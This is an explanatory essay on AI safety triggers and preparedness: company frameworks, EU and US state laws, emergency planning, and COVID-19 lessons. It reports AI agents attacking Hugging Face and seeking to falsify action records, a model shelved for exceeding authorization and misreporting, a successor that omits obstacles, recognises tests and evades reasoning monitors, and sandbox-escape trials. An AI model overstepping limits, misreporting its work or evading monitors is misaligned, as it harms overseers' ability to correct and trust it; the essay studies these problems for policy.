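The ideal test for the weapons tripwire would be to give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they could make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so researchers use harmless substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology trial, or ask the model questions. A model that fails easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may be far from it too. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to design "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within about a year. If a model passes those, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the capability, and the company should assume that it may have it.

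Testers can miss a capability if they use the wrong instructions or don't give the model the right tools. They can also see one that isn't there if the model memorised the answers during training. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever completely rule out a dangerous capability, so he suggests leaving a margin by requiring the safeguard when a model gets near the tripwire.

A rule that takes effect at a capability threshold needs a threshold low enough to leave time to build the safeguard. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes a year to build. Work must then start by the time models reach an eighth of the dangerous level. If the company tests only every four months, a model just below the threshold at one test may have doubled in capability by the next, so the threshold should be a sixteenth. A threshold that low will also trigger work on some capabilities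 that never become dangerous, and people who have responded to a few such false alarms will want to raise it.

### When the safeguard does not exist

A commitment can require safeguards that do not exist yet. In 2024, users could trick almost any chatbot into breaking its rules, and developers had no reliable way to stop them. Nobody could reliably detect a model that was seeking power for itself, either. If a model crosses the tripwire before the required safeguards exist, the company has promised to wait for them, possibly for years, and it will be most tempted to rewrite the promise then.

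A commitment can still help by giving a company's engineers a deadline. If managers expect a dangerous capability in two years, they know when the defences must be ready and can start hiring now. Anthropic said its commitments had forced its security and safety teams to grow quickly for this reason.

### The first promises

Companies began publishing frameworks in late 2023. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, a "living document". Anthropic defined a series of safety levels, modelled on those for biological laboratories, and promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind's framework listed possible safeguards but left the company to choose among them case by case.

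Around the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this sort before the next summit, in France. Each company would set and publish its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from governments "as appropriate". In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

Karnofsky noticed that no company had explained how it chose its thresholds. He did not blame the companies, because thorough research might have taken years while the models kept improving. That is a good reason to publish rough thresholds early, but thresholds are easy to change when nobody has justified them.

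OpenAI changed its own rules for releasing models in April 2025. According to Fortune, it had previously refused to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Now it would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 framework scored models after counting their safeguards. A very capable model could already qualify if its safeguards brought its score down to medium. The second change matters more because it made OpenAI's limit depend on what its least careful competitor releases.

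The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" could open up new routes, and must have safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the new version clearer than the old one, but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it barely specifies how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

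### Astra reaches the Critical level

The framework faced its hardest test on 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had a Critical capability for computer attacks. OpenAI published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The company acted before it was certain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after reaching this conclusion, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and much of the work on the model stopped until engineers could move it to more secure systems. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. The pause that followed the attack on Hugging Face also slowed Astra's development, so the threshold accounts for only part of the delay.

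On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Under the framework, a model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

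OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model anyway, with its system card dated 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with a programme for defenders to follow. The ordinary version refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The real odds are lower because other systems also monitor for misuse, but OpenAI alone decided that they were low enough.

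The Critical threshold worked in one respect, because it changed what OpenAI did, at some sacrifice, before anyone had used Astra to hurt people. But OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face and was the first model rated Critical. The models that carried out the attack were therefore below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI had set the threshold in the wrong place and discovered this by accident. It has since accepted that it needs to go beyond the existing framework.

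### A model held back for its conduct

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. The company said this was because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A tripwire based on a capability threshold would not catch this problem, because a model can be more dangerous than the last one without being more skilled if it is less likely to stop where it should.

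OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a broader system. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. Reviewers assess the model's conduct and the safeguards around it as well as its abilities. The company also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

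OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's findings. The model is rated Critical for computer attacks, and it is the first OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

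thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting all this and doubts that the safeguards would hold when it mattered most. The second point is a judgement, but the findings do give it some support, since monitoring is one of the main safeguards. Outsiders also cannot tell how much better GPT-6.2 had to be than GPT-6.1. OpenAI clearly applied a standard, because holding a finished model back is expensive, but its explanation to the public contained no number that anyone could check.

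### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic originally pledged to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The reason for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early commitments could include an "escape clause" for this case, and hoped nobody would need it soon because the few leading developers had all shown interest in such commitments.

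The problem is that the clause can easily take effect. Suppose a company has four serious rivals, and each is 90% likely to behave responsibly. The chance that all four do is about 66%, so even a company that means to keep its promise has roughly a one-in-three chance of being excused from it. Leading companies are also seldom far ahead of one another. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead may therefore lapse when competition is close, which is when people cut the most corners.

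Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's general position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He does want to slow development, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

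His critics think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Their bill would avoid the escape clause, at least within the United States, but officials would still have to determine whether a system was too powerful before anyone built it.

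Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, although it no longer promises to make such delays. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it will wait longer if those improvements are not good enough by then. A company can therefore show restraint without a pledge, but rivals, customers and governments cannot plan around restraint that depends on its managers' judgment at the time.

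### A trigger in European law

The European Union has a trigger that companies cannot rewrite. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. A common rule of thumb gives the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

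The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Once a model is in the category, the developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The presumption itself does not require anyone to stop training.

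| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products such as medical devices |

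For four months the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The last two dates in the table, which apply to particular uses of AI and not to the most powerful models, were postponed from August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported the change in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Lawmakers moved the deadlines because Europe had its own version of the missing safeguard, as the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

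Compute makes a good trigger because developers have to know in advance how much a training run will use. They plan the run months ahead, reserve the chips and pay for the electricity, and an inspector can compare the records. Unlike a capability test, a compute threshold can take effect before there is a model to test.

But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to do more with the same number of calculations. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous skill halves every year. A skill that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and half that in 2027, when the presumption would no longer cover it. The threshold also ignores the extra computing that a finished model can use to reason before it answers. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but it would have to notice the problem first. Meanwhile, many models above the threshold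 will do no serious harm.

These mistakes are tolerable because the consequences are mild. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to run some tests and complete some paperwork. If crossing the same threshold led to a ban, Europe would forbid useful models and allow some dangerous ones that took little compute to train.

### Measuring what comes out

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes a different measure. Developers would show they have sufficient safeguards each time their models pass an agreed threshold. The thresholds would be set mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). If a model typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

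Perplexity measures the result of training rather than the computation used, so it reflects efficiency gains that a count of calculations misses. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures as a starting point, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

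| Trigger | Earliest warning | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Anyone with access to the developer's records | Developers need less of it each year |
| Perplexity | During training | For now, only the developer | Misses gains from reasoning |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Outsiders, if the developer lets them in | Tests can miss a capability |
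| Conduct in tests | Once there is a model to test | Outsiders, if the developer lets them in | Models may recognise the test |

No measure in the table is good enough on its own, but they fail in different ways, so a regulator could use the early, crude ones to decide which models to assess with the slow, careful ones. The European law already works a little like this, since developers must test any model that crosses the compute threshold.

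OpenAI proposes making the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor a model effectively. This is sensible but awkward for OpenAI, because its latest model is better at evading monitors in some tests. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### Does a trigger solve the timing problem?

Setting rules in advance can save months after the evidence arrives, because the argument about what to do has already taken place. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the danger, whereas the Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after the attack that prompted it.

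The Collingridge dilemma recurs when people choose a threshold, because they must choose it while they still know little. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes rules that people might have written in 2020, such as a pause if AI seemed to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should now honour the promises they would have made. The right promise is easy to invent afterwards, and people in 2020 might have picked signs that proved trivial. But the essay correctly observes that a threshold looks less alarming as one gets near it. That is a good argument for writing thresholds down early and for making someone other than the developer responsible for moving them.

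Some proposals leave the threshold for action to be decided later. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) would have countries agree to act when AI came too close to escaping human control, and would let national AI safety institutes decide when that was. One commenter called it clickbait to announce a solution and then leave the crucial details to somebody else. That was a bit harsh, since an institute can revise a threshold much faster than diplomats can revise a treaty, but countries would be signing without knowing when they would have to act. Similarly, scientists from several countries proposed in 2024 that no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody had settled what counts as meaningful approval. It is unclear, for example, whether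 an engineer who clicks "yes" on a thousand changes a day has meaningfully approved them.

To address that problem, Amodei would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let the authorities extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of improvement a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait gives people time to study each model without first agreeing on which capability is dangerous, though they would still have to agree on which models are "much more capable".

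The remaining problem is enforcement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that many initiatives rest on voluntary promises or broad principles. Carnegie Endowment's paper said at the outset that promises alone would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and the record since then supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted real delays, but both have also loosened their own rules, and nobody had the power to stop them. Amodei now wants legislation that would let authorities block the training or release of a model that doesn't meet the safety standard for its capability level. An authority with that power would need its own skilled testers, early access to the models and a legal procedure quick enough to matter. Building all of this takes much longer than writing a threshold.

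## What can be prepared before a threat is clear?

A government can hire testers and draft legal procedures before it knows which danger they will have to deal with. These are preparedness measures, steps taken before a threat is clear that make a later response faster or more effective. Some of these measures demand more knowledge than others. Roughly:

| What improves | Examples | What people must know first |
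|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection | Incident reports, audits, protection for whistleblowers | What a warning sign might look like and who would see it first |
| Shorter lead time | Emergency plans, drills, hotlines between governments | A few plausible emergencies and who would have to act |
| Less damage | Backups, vaccine research, spare hospital beds | What needs protecting, though not from whom |
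| Easier correction | Review dates, data collection, expiry dates for rules | Only that the rule may turn out to be wrong |

Any of these preparations can begin without an estimate of when a threat will arrive or how likely it is. But someone has to choose what to watch and what to protect, and a poor choice can leave a government well prepared for the wrong threat.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report dangers to officials. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its most demanding requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and what safeguards they apply. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model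 could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

A company can still loosen its framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, but it must publish any important change and a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models. This duty is valuable because the attack on Hugging Face began inside a company.

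New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendments to March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the act's text with California's and removed a separate test based on a model's training cost. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

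| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

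### Would they have caught the July attack?

California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and the test was meant to measure their hacking skills rather than provoke deception. However, lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially" increased risk.

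The deadlines would also have made little difference. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 23 July under a 72-hour rule and by 4 August under California's. But the warning signs went back to late May, and a shorter deadline does not help until someone recognises the danger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a little better, because its deadline runs from when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that ignored obvious signs could therefore be late before it admitted anything was wrong.

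The public will see little of these reports, because California and Illinois both exempt them from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, and Illinois from January 2029. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report could help future attackers, but it means outside researchers will have to wait for the summaries.

The Illinois audits look stricter. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must be able to see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. However, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A company that sets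 a careless threshold and stays within it could therefore pass.

The state penalties are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, and Illinois can fine companies up to $3 million for repeat violations. European fines can be much larger. Bad publicity may worry developers more than the fines.

### Could Washington override the states?

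President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois enacted its own law despite strong opposition from his administration. An executive order can direct government lawyers to sue a state, but it cannot repeal a state's law. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* called the three laws essentially a national framework, created without federal action. The voluntary accord of September does not displace them either.

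Congress could override the state reporting duties, and California's law, under its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The effect on detection would depend on what replaced them. California and Illinois both allow developers to meet the reporting duty by following a federal standard that is about as strict or stricter, so a single national rule of that kind would do little to weaken detection. If Congress cancelled the state duties and added nothing, officials would again have to rely on what companies chose to tell them.

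### Planning for an AI emergency

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US federal government could act on a report once it arrives. They took their method from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what form the next threat will take. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, worked out how officials might learn of the threat and respond, and looked for gaps. They did not estimate how likely each scenario was.

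In the first scenario, a company uses its AI to speed up its AI research tenfold. Evaluators can no longer tell whether the system is deceiving them. The safety team asks for a pause, but managers refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. The company then loses control of the system. Some employees see the danger but don't know whom in government to tell.

In the second scenario, a more careful developer stops work on a powerful model until it has better safeguards. Meanwhile, a foreign state steals the model, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company trusts its safeguards and publishes a model that can help people design biological weapons. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

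Officials could do little after the second or third emergency, because nobody can recall a model once others have copies. Wasil and colleagues therefore focus on preventing those two. If the first occurs, they want the government to halt the system's development, secure the model and bring together experts on AI and national security within 48 hours.

A warning can fail at three stages. It might never reach the government, it might reach an official who does nothing with it, or it might reach the right people when they have no plan. The second stage is easy to overlook. A junior official might not know where to send a report, and a senior one might not see why faster AI research is a security problem.

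Their ten proposals are mostly ordinary emergency planning:

- To hear of a danger sooner, officials would interview employees of AI companies regularly, staff a hotline with people who understand AI, and place inspectors inside companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants.
- To respond faster, they would set up a preparedness office, write plans with clear triggers and contact details, hold drills, divide responsibilities between agencies and teach more officials about the risks.
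- The government would also make sure that developers protect powerful models from theft, and would arrange ways to alert other countries.

Most of these cost little and would be useful in many emergencies, but inspectors cost more and need legal access. Some responses in the scenarios are far more drastic. Wasil and colleagues think the United States would probably nationalise advanced AI development in the first scenario. Planning for that possibility is very different from deciding now to nationalise.

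The study is a desk exercise in which the same people invented the emergencies and judged the response. A drill with real officials would test the plans much better. The study also dates from 2024, when an executive order by President Biden required developers to report safety-test results to the federal government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so federal officials lost a source of warnings before any of the state laws took effect. The first scenario has become less remote since the study was written, because it begins with a company whose AI had already made research two to three times faster, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was not far below that.

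### A channel to Beijing

Governments may also need to explain an AI incident to one another quickly. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) covers an agreement that followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China described the arrangement simply as an AI dialogue in its statement.

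The two governments do not have to agree about superintelligence to find such a channel useful. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July. Beijing might have taken this for an American attack, and a prompt explanation could have eased tensions. But Washington could not have given one for about a week, because OpenAI itself did not know until then. China would also have had to believe the explanation, and a government might claim "our AI did it without permission" after a deliberate attack too. The channel would work better if companies kept records that the other side's experts could check.

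### Warning about a kind of threat

Emergency plans start from specific scenarios, and the real emergency may not resemble any of them. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, start instead from the conditions in which people create threats. They argue that it is often easier to warn usefully about a class of threats than to work out in detail how to create one. An analyst can see that AI is making weapons research cheaper without inventing a new weapon. Such a warning also avoids some of the problem Nielsen raises about publishing instructions.

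They cite evidence that AI has abruptly sped up some scientific research. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold now does. Before AI, researchers found about 2,500 new stable inorganic materials a year, so the nearly 400,000 that one AI project reported would have taken about 160 years. An analyst in 2015 could have said that the pace was uncertain, but would have had little basis for predicting either advance within a decade.

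The cost of searching for ways to break codes is also changing. Six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might take a year and more than $1 million to produce one promising idea. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most of those methods will be worthless, but one that works is enough if checking them is cheap.

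A government can use a warning this general to identify which of its plans depend on science moving slowly, such as plans for weapons meant to stay useful until late in the century, but not to choose which defence to buy. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different ways to respond to an attack, so that one discovery cannot defeat them all. They admit that they have found no satisfactory answer to the danger that small groups will gain very destructive abilities. Stocks of countermeasures might help, but governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

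### Limiting the damage

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues propose a way to choose such protections in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. They describe a chain of events in which developers create an ability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, and that use causes an initial harm with wider effects. Restrictions on developers target the early steps, while adaptation targets the later ones in three ways.

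To prepare for an AI-assisted attack on a hospital's computers, police can make attackers more likely to be caught, which may deter some from trying (avoidance). The hospital can repair its software so that an attack fails (defence), and keep paper records and spare equipment so that patients are safe if an attack succeeds (remedy). Each measure requires less knowledge of the attacker than the one before. To deter someone, officials need some idea of who might attack and why, but paper records help no matter who the attacker is.

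Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to election manipulation and to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They want societies to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses and put them into effect. They consider a society resilient if it can do this well, even for risks it has not faced before.

One argument for adaptation is that restrictions weaken as AI gets cheaper. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today and the cost halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $100,000, and a rule that once covered three companies would have to cover thousands of people. Restrictions on the leading developers can still provide time to prepare, but somebody has to use that time to repair software or stock medicines. Restrictions have to prevent any harm that nobody could recover from.

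### Rules that expect to be wrong

Any of these measures may turn out to be badly designed. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), by Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen, uses "planned adaptation" for programmes that both revise their rules when new knowledge appears and work to produce that knowledge. The paper looked for such programmes in American health, safety and environmental regulation and found few.

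Air pollution regulation is one example. Since 1977, the law has required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. In 1997, the EPA set its first limits on very fine particles while people were still disputing the evidence, and Congress funded research to inform the next review. In 2006, the EPA cut the daily limit for these particles from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre.

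In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes the rules. The investigators can therefore criticise a rule without defending their own earlier decision. Governments could copy this arrangement for AI without knowing what the first serious accident will be.

Setting a review date does not guarantee that the review will happen on time. US law requires the EPA to review its particle limits at least every five years, but the agency finished reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 and 2024, so only the last gap was short enough. Even so, the deadline gave health groups legal grounds to sue over late reviews, and British asbestos workers never had a deadline they could enforce this way.

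A sunset clause goes further by making a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This protects people from powers that would otherwise stay in force because nobody repealed them. It can also end a useful programme by accident, as when American security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them in time. Sunset clauses suit emergency powers better than they suit reporting duties, which cost little and become more useful as the data build up.

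California's AI law has part of this design. Incident reports supply the data, and by January 2027 the state's technology department must begin annual reviews of which models and companies the law should cover. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer meets the definition. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The Montreal Protocol was more flexible because its members could tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section on rulemaking authority, which may let officials correct some details themselves.

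### COVID-19: a fast vaccine

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test of preparation. Virologists knew that coronaviruses as a family were dangerous, even though they did not know this one would appear. Two others had already caused deadly outbreaks, SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012.

Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine works best if it trains the immune system to recognise the shape the spike has before entry. In 2017 a team that included researchers from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed that replacing two amino acids in the MERS spike held it in that shape.

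Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020. By 13 January, the NIH and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design that used the same two changes. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, 63 days later, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Corbett and colleagues described the work that year and, in their paper's title, credited "prototype pathogen preparedness", which means studying one member of a virus family to prepare for its relatives.

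Preparation helped researchers design a COVID-19 vaccine in three days, but the remaining stages, mainly trials, manufacturing and authorisation, took another 340. Even that was unusually fast, because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and because the virus was so common that the trials gave results quickly. Researchers were also lucky that the family they had studied, coronaviruses, was one they could make effective vaccines against. Decades of research have not produced an effective HIV vaccine, so a pandemic caused by a more difficult virus might have gone very differently.

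### A misleading ranking

General preparedness has a less impressive record. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated 195 countries on a 100-point scale for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first with 83.5, and New Zealand ranked 35th with 54. More than a million Americans later died of COVID-19, while New Zealand had one of the lowest death rates in the rich world.

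*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study in *The Lancet*, covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or death rates among those infected, after adjusting for factors such as age. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor. If the link with trust was causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of infections. Doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%.

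Others think the index did better than this. Countries with good health systems find and record more of their deaths, which makes them look worse in a comparison of official figures. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index and so had an interest in defending it, but counting excess deaths is a sound way to deal with poor records. The *Lancet* study also tried to correct for under-reporting, and it measured different outcomes over a different period, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other.

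The index may well measure something useful and still predict poorly what a particular government will do. It could show that a country had laboratories and a plan, but not whether its leaders would use them or whether the public would follow their advice. A similar score for AI preparedness could count testers, plans and reporting laws, but a president could still ignore them.

### What preparation costs

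A good score on a preparedness index can make people careless. In February 2020 Trump held up the Global Health Security Index at a press conference as evidence that the United States was ready for an epidemic. An AI company could present a clean audit in the same way, even if the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own rules.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 5 describe a real danger. If its staff recognise 90% of the real dangers and wrongly pass on 5% of the other reports, senior officials will get about 54 warnings, and only one in 12 will be real. The officials might soon stop reading the warnings. Better training would help, as would a second check before warnings reach them.

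Some detection measures involve watching people. Wasil and colleagues suggest that officials monitor public forums and social media for signs of AI breakthroughs, which could easily grow into surveillance of researchers. Singapore told citizens it would use data from its COVID-19 app only to trace infections, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Governments should write limits on use into law before they collect data, because people who feel deceived will be less willing to report the next danger.

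Emergency powers need limits for the same reason. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed the government to rule by decree with no fixed end date. It withdrew the power in June, but nothing in the law had required it to. A power to shut down AI models could also be abused, for example against a company the president dislikes. An expiry date and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that risk without delaying the first response.

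Unused capacity also costs money to maintain. In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks for a pandemic. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state stopped maintaining them after 2011 to save less than $6 million a year, and it had to look for ventilators in 2020. The decision to stop was understandable, since legislators faced a yearly bill to prepare for a pandemic they could not yet see. Capacity that people use regularly is easier to keep. A team that tests every new AI model has work to do each month, and its members will already know the companies and the systems when an emergency comes.
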